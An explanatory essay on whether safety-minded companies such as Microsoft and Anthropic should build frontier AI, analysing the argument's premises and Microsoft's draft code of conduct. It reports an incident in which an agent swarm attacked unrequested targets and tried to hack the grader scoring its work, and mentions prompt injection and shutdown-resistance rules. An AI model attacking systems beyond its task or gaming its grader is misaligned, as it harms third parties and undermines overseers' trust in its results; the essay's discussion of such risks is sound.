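# The argument that safety-minded technology companies should lead AI development

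## Why companies that call AI dangerous build it anyway

Several people who run leading artificial intelligence companies also warn that the technology could slip out of human control. One is Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, the division that develops Microsoft's own AI models. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) asked how anyone could control a system designed to keep getting smarter than humans, and wrote that no developer, safety researcher or policy expert he had met had a reassuring answer. In the same essay he announced a new Microsoft team to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human performance, but in a form he promised would stay limited and controllable.

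Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also warns about the technology his company builds. In September 2026 he told the United Nations Security Council that AI, if managed poorly, could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Sam Altman, whose company OpenAI makes ChatGPT, told the same meeting: "We could lose control of the future to AI." Six days earlier, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) had pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public, which he thought a poor qualification for deciding how fast the race should go.

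These executives have an argument for building AI while warning that it is dangerous. To follow it, readers need to know what they are building and what they fear from it.

### Frontier AI and the problem of controlling it

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time. "General" excludes systems that excel at a single job, such as chess programs. The frontier moves, so a model that was at the frontier two years ago is ordinary now. By June 2026, models were writing most of the code at the major AI companies, though four years earlier they could barely write a coherent line, as Amodei noted in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. They can also break into computer systems, as Suleyman told Fortune (Herrera, 2026, *‘Now's the time’ for top labs to coordinate on safety*). They have also begun to help build their successors.

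Developers train a frontier model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until it does well on enormous amounts of text and on practice tasks. Because they do not write its behaviour line by line, as programmers do with ordinary software, they then test the model to find out how it behaves. During training, the model may have picked up ways of pursuing a goal that nobody intended, and the tests may miss them.

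Alignment means making an AI system's aims and conduct match what people intend, while containment means limiting what the system can do or reach, whatever its aims. Suleyman says that to contain a system is to "secure and control" it, and to align it is to make it care enough about people not to harm them. Suppose a company puts an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, in charge of its accounts. If the agent is aligned, it won't send money where it shouldn't. Containment would block such a payment even if the agent attempted it, either by requiring a human signature for every payment or by running the agent on a machine with no connection to the bank.

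Good containment keeps a badly aligned agent from doing much harm as long as the barriers hold, and a broken barrier matters less if the agent is well aligned. But an agent with no outside access is not very useful, so customers and developers keep wanting to give it a little more. Containment also gets harder as models get better at breaking into computers.

Both kinds of failure occurred in a 2026 incident at OpenAI, when a swarm of the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, described agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and that had nothing to do with their task. Some sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm tried to hack into the "grader" that scored its work. The agents pursued something their operators had not intended, and the limits around them did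 not hold.

Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. Amodei worries about the same degree of misalignment in a more capable swarm, which he thinks could, within six to twelve months, take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That is one executive's forecast, and it may be wrong in either direction. The incident itself is harder to dismiss, and he says similar but milder ones have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

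Suleyman also points out that a system that can keep improving itself must be aligned and contained repeatedly for as long as it exists, since a check it passed last year shows little about what it has since become. Every start-up and government that runs such a system has to do this, as well as the leading laboratories. So do people with bad intentions, and they won't do it. One company's care can therefore protect the world only up to a point, and what other companies do matters a great deal.

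### Why people speak of a race

Anthropic and Microsoft have many rich rivals. In the United States, the main ones at or near the frontier are OpenAI, Google, Meta and the AI division of Elon Musk's SpaceX. In China they include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. A stronger model brings in customers and investors, whose money pays for the computing power to train the next model, so a company that falls behind finds it harder to catch up. Karpf describes a handful of companies in an "outright race to win market share and attract investor cash", and calls this a recipe for the worst possible outcomes.

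A company that spends two extra months on safety testing releases its model two months later, and in those months its rivals sell theirs. Each company therefore has a reason to test a little less than it would like in order to keep up, even if all of them would prefer that everyone tested thoroughly. People in the field call this a race to the bottom. Amodei uses the phrase and blames commercial incentives. Suleyman writes of a "collective action problem", in which less safe kinds of superintelligence might develop faster and operate more freely than safer ones.

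Governments are also racing each other, chiefly the United States and China. Amodei wants Washington to seek an understanding with Beijing on AI safety while keeping export controls, which restrict what American technology China may buy. The American government has shown little interest in restraint. At the Security Council session where Amodei and Altman asked for safeguards, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were "not a reason to pause" AI development.

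Amodei reports that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems now do more of the work of building the next generation, which the field calls recursive self-improvement. If he is right, a company that leads in AI research may be able to use its AI to extend that lead, which makes being first more important. He also warns that, left unchecked, the process could move faster than people's ability to understand and control what they are making.

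Suleyman's essay rejects "narratives about a race to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at all tasks), but news reports described his announcement as part of such a race. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) presented the new team as Microsoft's attempt to catch up in an expensive and crowded contest. Albergotti's *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (2025) described the company as joining the race "with a caveat", which was that it would put human control ahead of maximum capability. Suleyman told Albergotti that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission". Both descriptions can be true, because a company can sincerely dislike the race and still leave its competitors less time by entering it.

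### Microsoft and Anthropic

Microsoft is one of the largest listed companies in the world, and its software and cloud-computing business long predates the present wave of AI. It entered frontier AI as an investor, putting $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019 and much more later, and built OpenAI's models into its own products. Suleyman, who had co-founded the AI companies DeepMind and Inflection, joined in March 2024 to lead its AI division, as Windows Central's *Microsoft’s AI chief Mustafa Suleyman has warned* reports.

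For some time after that, Microsoft could not build its own frontier models. Fortune (2025) reported that its agreement with OpenAI barred it from pursuing AGI research independently and limited the size of its models by capping the total number of calculations used to train each one. Suleyman called this "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's scale. The two companies revised the agreement in the autumn of 2025, and he announced the superintelligence team within weeks.

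In June 2026 Suleyman presented seven new models, including ones for reasoning and coding, and described them as building blocks for future superintelligence (Jungco, 2026, *Microsoft AI CEO*). By August the superintelligence team had a new leader, Ali Farhadi, who described a long-term mission of self-sufficiency in AI (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft 2.5*).

Microsoft is an unusually clear example. A contract had kept it from building frontier models, and when the contract changed it began building them, while its own head of AI was writing that nobody knew how to guarantee the safety of the most advanced systems. Microsoft had an ordinary business reason to do this, since no company likes to depend on a supplier that also competes with it. The safety argument may still be sound, but it has to be judged on its merits, because Microsoft would have had reason to build the models without it.

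Anthropic is much younger and does little else. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021 as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose. Amodei, one of the founders, came to AI from biology. He had been OpenAI's vice president of research and led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3, the forerunners of the models behind ChatGPT. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he joined the field in 2014 in the hope of speeding up medical research, was working on AI's risks by 2016, and faced a "haunting question", whether he should work in the field at all. He helped found Anthropic because he concluded that a careful company could draw the whole industry towards safer practice.

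If they stopped developing AI, Microsoft would lose a business it regards as central to its future but would still have other products to sell, while Anthropic would lose nearly everything. Karpf notes that Anthropic had two profitable quarters in a row and was boasting of a $30 trillion market to come. This does not make its leaders insincere, but the people judging whether the danger justifies continuing have a large stake in the answer.

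### The objection

A simple objection to these arguments is that companies should not build something this dangerous. No law obliges Microsoft or Anthropic to train frontier models. An engineer who thought a bridge had a one in ten chance of collapsing would not open it to traffic, and Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at more than 10%. When Herrera raised that estimate, Suleyman dismissed it as "not really a helpful frame". Some people in the industry have acted on the objection. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives.

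Someone who tells the Security Council that his own industry could endanger humanity owes the public an explanation of why he stays in it, whatever he privately believes. A cynic could treat such warnings as advertising, since a product that might end the world must be powerful. Amodei acknowledges that his talk of risk has brought accusations of hype.

Suleyman has put the objection almost as bluntly as its supporters do. "If we can't align it, we should not build it," he told Axios, according to International Business Times' *If AI cannot be aligned with humans, companies should stop building it* (2026). Amodei grants in a parenthesis that Anthropic would stop if it ever ceased to believe that AI can be built safely. Both men accept the principle in a conditional form, but they disagree with objectors about what to do while nobody knows whether alignment will work. Objectors want companies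 to wait until someone can show that it will, while the two companies keep building and promise to stop if they learn that it won't.

Others have taken the warnings as a reason for governments to step in. Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, told the Security Council that AI companies themselves admit the risk of catastrophe, and called for frontier AI to be licensed, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, understood the executives to be saying that the world could not leave it to them to prevent disaster, and he agreed. Licences and common standards would change the conditions under which companies build AI, but they would not settle whether a company that believes its own warnings should build it before such rules exist.

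The benefits of AI answer part of the objection. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he writes that his father died of an illness for which a cure arrived only a few years later. Delaying AI can therefore also lead to deaths, which have to be weighed against the risks of building it. But while the benefits are a reason for someone to build advanced AI eventually, they do not explain why a company that fears catastrophe should help build it now, before anyone knows how to prevent that catastrophe.

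Amodei also argues that the size of the risk from AI depends on how carefully people train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. He may be right, and that is a good reason to build AI carefully, but a company that built no AI would, on the face of it, add no risk.

The argument for building AI despite its dangers is that others will soon build advanced AI whatever Microsoft or Anthropic does. On this view, if a careful company gives up its place at the frontier, less careful companies or rival states will take the lead.

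## The argument step by step

The claim about rivals is only one part of the responsible-incumbent argument, the case for careful, established companies. The full argument has six premises.

1. Replacement: others will soon build advanced AI whether or not this company takes part.
2. Care: this company takes more care than whoever would lead in its place.
3. Influence: the company can make AI safer only from the frontier, or far better from there than from anywhere else.
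4. Speed: the company's taking part adds less danger than its care and influence remove.
5. No better option: no workable alternative, such as agreed restraint, is open.
6. Moral: it is permissible, or even required, to do a dangerous thing if others would do it worse.

Conclusion: the company should build frontier AI.

People who use the argument seldom state every step. In a passage quoted by Lawfare, Anthropic calls its position "a calculated bet" and says that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave that ground to developers who care less about safety. Anthropic states the points about replacement and care there, along with the conclusion, but it leaves out speed and the alternatives and takes the moral premise for granted.

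### What each premise claims

The replacement premise concerns what happens if one company leaves, which is a much narrower claim than that nobody can stop AI. Eisikovits (2024) disputes the broader claim in *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, pointing out that companies selling AI profit when people believe it. His counterexample is smartphones, which seemed a permanent part of life until American school districts started banning them. Karpf also thinks nothing about AI's future is inevitable, since regulation changes what is profitable. Both could be right and the replacement premise could still be true, because governments acting together might be able to stop AI even if Anthropic could not stop it by leaving.

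The premise is false if the whole field slows down a lot when one company leaves. The word "soon" matters because if rivals needed five more years without the company, its departure would give the world that extra time. If nobody else were going to build advanced AI at all, the company would be the source of the danger it warns about, however careful it was.

Replacement is also more complicated than one rival taking another's place. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, found that comparing a person with whoever would take their job misses further replacements, because the replacement leaves a post that somebody else then fills. If Anthropic closed, its researchers would join other laboratories and its customers would buy from them. That might make the other laboratories more careful, or faster, or both. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that had helped to popularise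 reasoning about replaceability, warned in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) that people need much more detailed analysis before they can be confident that being replaceable makes their impact small.

The care premise compares the company with its actual replacement, who may not be the most reckless actor in the field. If Google would lead after Anthropic left, Anthropic has to be more careful than Google. A company can meet this condition and still not be careful enough. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he thinks Anthropic can be the best of the alternatives and still fall short of what the situation requires. The premise fails if the replacement would be just as careful, or if the pressure to stay ahead erodes the company's care. Without the premise, there is no safety reason to prefer the company to its replacement,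 and if the replacement is more careful, the same reasoning becomes a reason for the company to leave.

The premise about influence is meant to explain why the company can't do its safety work without building leading models. According to this premise, researchers need the newest models to study their faults, and governments and rivals listen to commercially important companies. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), a long critique by the pseudonymous writer CA23, concedes that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. The premise is false if outsiders could find the same faults in models they had not built, or if rivals improve for other reasons. Dubach notes in *Two Anthropics* that similar safety frameworks at rival companies do not prove that Anthropic caused them, since shared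 regulatory pressure could also explain them.

A careful company without influence still makes its own systems safer. That helps where harm grows with market share. For example, fewer people will get help with a cyberattack if the most popular model refuses to give it. Safer systems help much less where a single badly controlled system could do the damage, because a careless rival is still running one.

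Even a careful and influential company can do harm by entering the race, because it speeds the race up. The speed premise is that this adds less danger than the company's care and influence remove. A break-even formula can express this comparison. If only this premise is false, rivals would still have built advanced AI without the company, but later, leaving more time for alignment research. Amodei accepts that this kind of danger exists and calls building the technology too fast "reckless".

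The premise that there is no better option is false if even one workable alternative exists, and in that case the company should take the alternative, whatever it has shown about its rivals. Companies can also influence whether this premise is true. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (posting as So8res, 2026), a long-standing critic of AI companies, is unsure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone if you can do it more safely than your competitors. He is confident, though, that anyone who does so has a greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances. A company that lobbied against restraint and then cited the lack of restraint as its reason to build would have helped make its own premise true.

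Without the moral premise, the other five claims describe a situation but don't establish what a company may do in it.

### Taking part, being at the frontier, and leading

The word "should" in the conclusion can mean three different things. The weakest claim is that the company may build advanced AI, meaning that it does nothing wrong by doing so. A stronger claim is that it must be at the frontier, and the strongest is that it must lead. All three depend on the replacement premise and on there being no better option, but they require stronger or weaker versions of the other premises.

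| Conclusion | Care | Influence | Speed | Moral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company may take part | At least as careful as its replacement | Not needed | Must hold at a participant's pace | Permission is enough |
| It must be at the frontier | More careful than its replacement | Needed: a company further back could not do the same good | Must hold at the frontier's pace | A duty |
| It must lead | More careful than any other company that could lead | Needed: first place must do much more good than second | Must hold at the pace of staying ahead | A duty |

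The passage Lawfare quotes supports at most the middle claim. It uses the plural "labs" and doesn't specify which of them should lead.

Leading needs a separate justification from being at the frontier, and the usual one is that a company well ahead can pause, work on safety and resume before anyone overtakes it. CA23 argues that Anthropic's real strategy is to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then use its lead for alignment research. It also estimates that this lead would give Anthropic less than a month. If that is right, the case for leading is weak even for someone who accepts the case for being at the frontier, because a company has to race hardest to lead and would gain very little time by doing so.

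### Careless companies and rival states

The argument also depends on who the rival is. When the rival is another company, people mostly fear accidents and corner-cutting, and a government could in principle bind both companies with the same law. That makes it hard to show that no better option exists.

When the rival is a state, the main fear is deliberate misuse. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei, who describes China as second only to the United States in AI capabilities, with an autocratic government that runs a high-tech surveillance state. "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me," he writes. Even an autocracy that aligned its systems very well could be a bad leader, because it would align them with its own aims. American law wouldn't bind it either, so the alternative to staying ahead of it would have to be a treaty or something like one. Eisikovits grants that the national-security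 case has "real purchase", but warns that surrendering to it completely favours an arms race over arms control and overlooks the poor countries where the major powers might use the weapons.

The state version gives a reason for someone in a democratic country to stay ahead, but it doesn't show that any particular company must, a gap its supporters sometimes overlook. Amodei writes that not building the technology deprives humanity of its benefits "or simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". That is plausible if every company in the democracies stopped, but if Anthropic alone stopped, OpenAI, Google and Meta would still be developing AI. To justify one company's role, a defender has to appeal again to the danger of careless domestic rivals, and domestic regulation is then a possible alternative again.

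### What being an incumbent adds

An established company brings money and data centres for training runs, customers through whom its safety standards can spread, and a reputation to lose. These assets make the influence premise more believable but the replacement premise less so, because the more a company contributes to the field, the harder it is to replace. A small start-up can say that its exit would change nothing, but Microsoft would have trouble saying so while also claiming that its presence changes a great deal.

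A company's size is no evidence that it is careful, and having money doesn't mean it knows how to align an AI system. Concern for its reputation gives a company reason to avoid scandals that customers will notice, but less reason to avoid a small chance of a disaster so large that nobody would be left to blame it. The same assets can also look like a threat. Axios reports that Amodei ranks AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, because they control large data centres, know best how to use frontier models and in some cases have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people.

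### George the chemist

Philosophers debated the moral premise long before frontier AI existed. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), J. J. C. Smart and Bernard Williams took opposite sides on utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall results for everyone. Williams, who opposed it, used the example of an imaginary chemist called George.

George has just finished his doctorate, is in poor health and can't find work. His wife has to support the family, and the strain is damaging their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he is opposed to such weapons. The chemist replies that refusing won't make the job or the laboratory go away, and that the job will go to a contemporary of George's who has no such scruples and will probably pursue the research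 with greater zeal. He is making the offer partly because that zeal alarms him.

According to Williams, a utilitarian would say that George should obviously accept. Williams thinks this answer is wrong and traces it to what he calls negative responsibility, the doctrine that people are as responsible for what they knowingly fail to prevent as for what they do. On that doctrine, he argues, other people's projects determine what a person must do, so George has to make weapons because a stranger is eager to make them. George would have to treat a conviction around which he has built his life as one satisfaction among many, to be dropped whenever the utilitarian calculation goes against it. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity, by which he means the link between a person's actions and convictions.

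Williams thought that "someone else will do worse" can count. In his companion case, Jim, a traveller in South America, comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one himself. Williams supposes that the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should shoot, but he denies that this is obvious. He thinks it may matter that the people at risk are actual and present and are begging Jim to accept. An AI executive who fears catastrophe faces stakes similar to Jim's or larger, but the work is much more like George's. It goes on for years, it pays well, and the people it might harm are scattered and have not asked anyone to do it.

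Philosophers have answered the integrity objection in several ways. Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, replied that people can overrule a strong moral feeling without losing their integrity. For example, someone revolted by animal experiments may consider what the experiments contribute to medicine and decide that the revulsion was excessive. MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, grants for the sake of argument that Williams is right about George, but says that integrity doesn't rule out the work for people who have no deep commitment against it, or who oppose it because they misjudge what would serve their commitments. He cites Friedrich Engels, who took a job he hated in a capitalist firm to pay for Karl Marx's research.

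MacAskill argues that the integrity objection has little force against the founders of AI companies, most of whom have wanted advanced AI for years. It has more force against a safety researcher who thinks nobody should be building advanced AI but works at a frontier company anyway.

Using George to defend an AI company has a more serious problem. George is preferable to the other man because he would do the job with less zeal, but a company that has to stay at the frontier can't work that way. It is more like a George who may keep the job only as long as he is among the best weapons researchers in the country. The company must then show that its safety work outweighs the progress it makes on the dangerous technology itself. This is the speed premise again, and the original case doesn't help establish it.

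### Glover on "someone else will do it"

Glover's own example was also a weapons scientist, who agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research but says, correctly, that if he doesn't do it someone else will. Glover saw that a hired killer or a gas-chamber attendant at Bergen-Belsen could give the same excuse, since there would always be another applicant for the job. Yet he thought the excuse was very hard to refute for anyone who, like him, judges acts by their consequences.

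Glover first separated "it makes no difference" from "it makes only a small difference". To answer the second, he imagined a village where a hundred armed bandits each steal one villager's lunch. The bandits later feel some qualms, so when they come back, each takes a single bean from each of a hundred plates. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has noticeably harmed any one villager. Glover concluded that where harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a fraction of it, which he called the principle of divisibility. This principle rules out the defence that an AI company's contribution to the race is too small to count.

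The principle doesn't settle cases where someone else would step in and do all of the harm. In Glover's view, asking "what if everyone did that?" doesn't settle them either. If the act is described fully, the question becomes what would happen if everyone took such a job when refusing would only pass it to someone equally qualified, and the answer is the same as before. Glover put more weight on side effects. The scientist could have done useful research instead. By taking the job, he gives the field a little respectability among colleagues who trust him, while a principled refusal might shift opinion and would leave him free to campaign without looking like a hypocrite. A man who takes the job meaning to do it slowly also has to lie every day, and Glover doubted that people can confine that kind of dishonesty to one part of their lives. He also described effects that feed on themselves,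 which he called spirals, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it.

Glover admitted that side effects won't always be enough to defeat the excuse. He thought it might succeed for an imagined scientist whom nobody listens to, with a large family and no other prospects. He wanted people to accept the excuse in such cases, and he rejected what he called the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's line that the lie may come into the world, and even dominate it, but not through me. Someone who follows that principle when the results are worse avoids taking part in the wrong, but other people will probably suffer for it.

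This verdict supports a leading AI company less than it first appears to. Glover remarked that a refusal by someone like Bertrand Russell, then a world-famous philosopher, could matter enormously. A company like Anthropic or Microsoft is in Russell's position. Its presence makes the work look respectable to investors, graduates and governments, and the world would notice if it withdrew for safety reasons. A defence of the company based on Glover has to count those effects as well.

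### Complicity

Some critics think it is a mistake to judge an action only by its effects. Suppose a man drives the getaway car for a robbery that would have gone ahead with another driver. Most people would still say that he took part in the robbery, even though he didn't change the outcome. Complicity is the responsibility a person takes on by knowingly contributing to a wrong, even if it would have happened anyway. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), teaching notes on Glover, raises a related doubt about fairness. According to the notes, Glover assumes that unfairness matters only when it burdens someone else, while his opponents think it is bad in itself.

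MacAskill offers Oskar Schindler as a counterexample. Schindler ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews, and nearly everyone admires him for it. He intended none of the harm, and he deliberately ran his factories less efficiently than his replacement would have done. So it can be right to take part in a wrong. But Schindler, like George, did good partly by doing the work badly, whereas a company at the frontier is trying to succeed at the dangerous work.

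Complicity also affects how honestly people weigh the good they do against the harm. According to a reply to MacAskill on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog, people feel wholly responsible for the good they do, while harm that they share with others feels less personal. The reply cites Allen, a Wall Street veteran, who said that everyone in the mortgage securitisation business would have to give more to charity than they had ever made to undo the harm they had caused. An AI company can make the same error by crediting itself with each safety measure its rivals copy and blaming the industry for the race.

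### If the first five premises are true

If the five factual premises are all true of some company, the world is safer with that company in the race. For somewho judges actions by their total results, the conclusion then follows as a duty, and the moral premise adds little to what they already believe.

People who reject that way of judging can still accept the weaker claim that the company may take part. MacAskill suggests asking the people whom a job seems to harm what they would want if they were well informed. His example is an altruistic engineer at a petrochemical company. Her replacement would emit at least as much carbon and give less away, so nobody is worse off if she takes the job. An AI catastrophe would also fall on almost everyone, so if the company's presence lowers the risk, almost everyone has reason to want it there. The comparison is imperfect because some harms from AI,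 such as lost jobs, may fall on different people depending on which company leads. MacAskill thinks that when someone causes as much harm as their replacement would, but to different people, the good they do has to be much greater than the harm.

It is harder to argue for a duty if results are not all that matters. Anyone who agrees with Williams about George will deny that a company must be at the frontier just because a worse one would take its place. Even on Glover's view, the claim that the company must lead needs the stronger forms of the premises about care, influence and speed.

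The permission also depends on facts that can change. MacAskill lists corruption among the risks for people who enter questionable careers to do good, since they could slowly adopt the values of their colleagues. He suggests that they declare their intentions publicly, so that backing out would be embarrassing, or sign a deed that legally binds them to give the money away. For a company, the equivalent would be a promise, enforceable by someone outside the company, to stop under stated conditions.

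## How Microsoft uses the argument

Microsoft's executives state some premises of the responsible-incumbent argument, imply others and omit the rest, so a reader has to reconstruct the argument before judging it. Most of what they do say comes from Suleyman, who was writing about the problem before he joined the company.

### The dilemma in *The Coming Wave*

Suleyman published *The Coming Wave*, written with Michael Bhaskar, in 2023, while running the start-up Inflection. The wave is AI and synthetic biology, the redesign of living things. He argued that useful technologies nearly always spread, because they get cheaper and because governments, companies and scientists all have strong reasons to pursue them.

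Every response to the wave seems to end badly. If the technologies spread unchecked, small groups could do enormous damage. Preventing that by force would take surveillance so thorough that it would be dystopian. If societies gave the technologies up, they would stagnate without the tools they need to maintain living standards. Suleyman concluded that containment looks impossible but that people have to make it possible anyway, and he proposed ten steps towards it.

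In one of those steps, Suleyman urged critics of a technology to help build it, since people who only comment from outside have little power to change its course. This is an early form of the influence premise, and his own career follows it. But he also wanted treaties, and he proposed using choke points, such as the few companies that can make advanced AI chips, to slow development and buy time. If governments can slow every developer by controlling chips, that may be a better option than backing the most careful one.

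The book supports only the broad claim that AI is very hard to stop. Microsoft's own history is better evidence on whether one company's absence would change anything. While its contract with OpenAI kept it from building frontier models, other companies continued to develop them. But this gives the replacement premise only limited support, because Microsoft was hardly absent in those years when it was paying for much of OpenAI's progress.

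### The humanist superintelligence essay

In his November 2025 essay, Suleyman returned to the problem as head of a team that was about to build the technology. He argued for humanist superintelligence, meaning very capable AI that stays under human control and serves people. He rejected both a race to AGI and the choice between "boom and doom", and he committed Microsoft to avoiding harm first and accelerating second.

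He wrote that until someone has a reassuring answer to the problem of control, people need to understand every option, including moving away from superintelligence or pursuing a different form of it. He chose a different form, in which Microsoft would build systems that "tend towards the domain specific", each expert in one field. He thought these would be easier to align and contain.

Narrow AI systems might be easier to make safe than general ones. Doctors can check the answers of a system that only diagnoses disease against test results. The system needs no access to bank accounts or power stations, and most of the damage from its mistakes is limited to the clinic. A general system has to be safe at every task it might take on, including ones its makers never thought of.

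Suleyman's main example was MAI-DxO, Microsoft's medical diagnosis system. It correctly diagnosed 85% of the Case Challenges in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which give readers a patient's symptoms and ask for a diagnosis. Human doctors managed about 20% at best, he wrote, and ordered many more expensive tests. But MAI-DxO is an orchestrator, meaning software that coordinates other models. This narrow product therefore relied on general-purpose models, and it got its best results with OpenAI's o3.

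His other examples are even broader. He promised a cheap AI companion for everyone who wants one, to help people learn, get things done and feel supported, which describes a general assistant. Microsoft's models are also a mix of narrow and general. On the website where it publishes its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, Microsoft AI lists narrow models for transcription, voices and images alongside MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model for "the complex problems that matter most".

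Suleyman's claim that narrow systems are safer is hard to reconcile with the argument for leading the frontier, because frontier AI is general by definition. If Microsoft builds only narrow systems, it isn't at the frontier and the argument doesn't apply to it, but if it builds general frontier models, it loses the safety advantage he claims for narrow ones.

The essay comes closest to the responsible-incumbent argument when it discusses the collective action problem. Suleyman concluded from that problem that companies and governments would have to coordinate, starting by being open about their plans and talking to regulators and the public. Someone else might conclude that careful developers have to get ahead of careless ones, but he never wrote that Microsoft must lead because its rivals are worse.

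### How close Microsoft comes to saying it

Suleyman sounded more like a competitor in interviews. David Sacks, then the White House's AI "czar", was pushing for rapid acceleration and less regulation. Goldman and Kahn reported in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (2025) that Suleyman called Sacks "totally right" about accelerating, which Suleyman said was critical for America and the West. Suleyman wanted to go as fast as possible without doing harm. He also wanted his team to work at "the absolute frontier", though he expected it to take several years to be fully on that path. In the announcement *MAI’s Superintelligence Team is built to pursue a bold new vision* (2025), he said the team's mission was to build "the safest, most capable systems that keep humans in control", and that he wanted Microsoft AI to be the best organisation in the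 world at building AI.

Suleyman says both that he wants to lead and that Microsoft is unusually careful. In December 2025 he promised that the company would not go on developing a system with the potential to "run away from us", and called this "kind of a novel position in the industry", according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025). This implies that some rivals would carry on. The same month, he said the company had earned its reputation by being careful, according to Open Magazine's *Inside the Rise of Mustafa Suleyman, the Man Steering Microsoft’s AI Conscience*. In September 2026 he complained to Herrera that there was too little agreement in the industry that technology exists to serve humanity.

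The responsible-incumbent argument joins those two claims with "because." Suleyman doesn't say that one claim is the reason for the other, but it is reasonable to infer that he means this.

Suleyman has also explained why the careful company would have to be rich. He told a podcast, cited by Open Magazine, that competing at the frontier will cost "hundreds of billions of dollars" over the next decade. Only a few companies can spend that much. He had previously tried to build AI at a smaller company, Inflection, which he and his co-founders set up as a public benefit corporation, the same legal form as Anthropic's. About two years later, Microsoft paid $650 million in a deal that in effect absorbed it.

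Suleyman's colleagues add little to the argument. His essay cites Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, only for his hope that AI could raise world economic growth to 10%, which is a case for having AI regardless of who builds it. Brad Smith, the company's president, came closer to making the argument in May 2023, when he told CBS's *Face the Nation* that slowing the technology would be extraordinarily difficult and that he did not expect China to join in.

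### The Humanist AI Code of Conduct

Microsoft's claim to be careful means nothing unless outsiders have something to check it against. In September 2026 the company gave them a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own MAI models. The draft is 37 pages long, according to Revell (2026) in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. It opens with the premise that "people matter more than AI", which Reece (2026), a software developer, quoted with approval on his blog. Microsoft wrote that its single overriding objective was for people to keep meaningful control, as Tilo reported in *Microsoft underscores human oversight in draft code of conduct on AI* (2026).

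Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, explained that the chain of command puts Microsoft's code first, then the policies of operators (organisations that build products on MAI models), then users' preferences. If a bank builds a customer-service assistant on an MAI model, customers can't override the bank's rules, and the bank can't override Microsoft's. Text that the assistant reads while working, such as a web page or a message from another AI system, has no authority by default. This rule is a defence against prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a document that the model will read.

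Some rules hold whatever an operator or user wants. The models must not help anyone make weapons of mass destruction or carry out a cyberattack, and they must not deceive people in order to escape oversight, as Gibson reported in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (2026). Another group of rules concerns control:

- A model must never resist interruption, correction or shutdown.
- It must not hide the record of its actions from human auditors.
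- A job that it does by itself has an agreed stopping point, and it may not continue or restart after that without fresh permission.
- Any sub-agent, a second AI system to which it hands part of the work, must operate under limits at least as strict and must also honour shutdown instructions.

If a model could finish a task only by seriously violating the code, it has to fail the task.

Several of these rules are specific enough to test, unlike most corporate principles. They also seem to be written for a general system. The draft's ban on helping with nuclear weapons would be largely unnecessary for a transcription model, so Microsoft appears to expect MAI models to be far more capable than the narrow systems in Suleyman's essay.

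Microsoft presented its draft code of conduct as a response to recent hacking campaigns by AI agents, which it said "prove that there's no time to waste" (Woollacott, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, 2026). OpenAI's swarm, the best-known case, would have broken many of the code's rules. But nobody had told the swarm to attack the targets it chose, so a written rule alone would not have stopped it. Developers still have to train models to obey the rules even when breaking them would help complete a task. Microsoft does not claim to have done this. It calls the code a north star and says it does not guarantee how models perform today. When Microsoft published the draft, it was not yet using the code in training. It planned a six-week consultation, a revised version towards the end of 2026, and use in model development from 2027.

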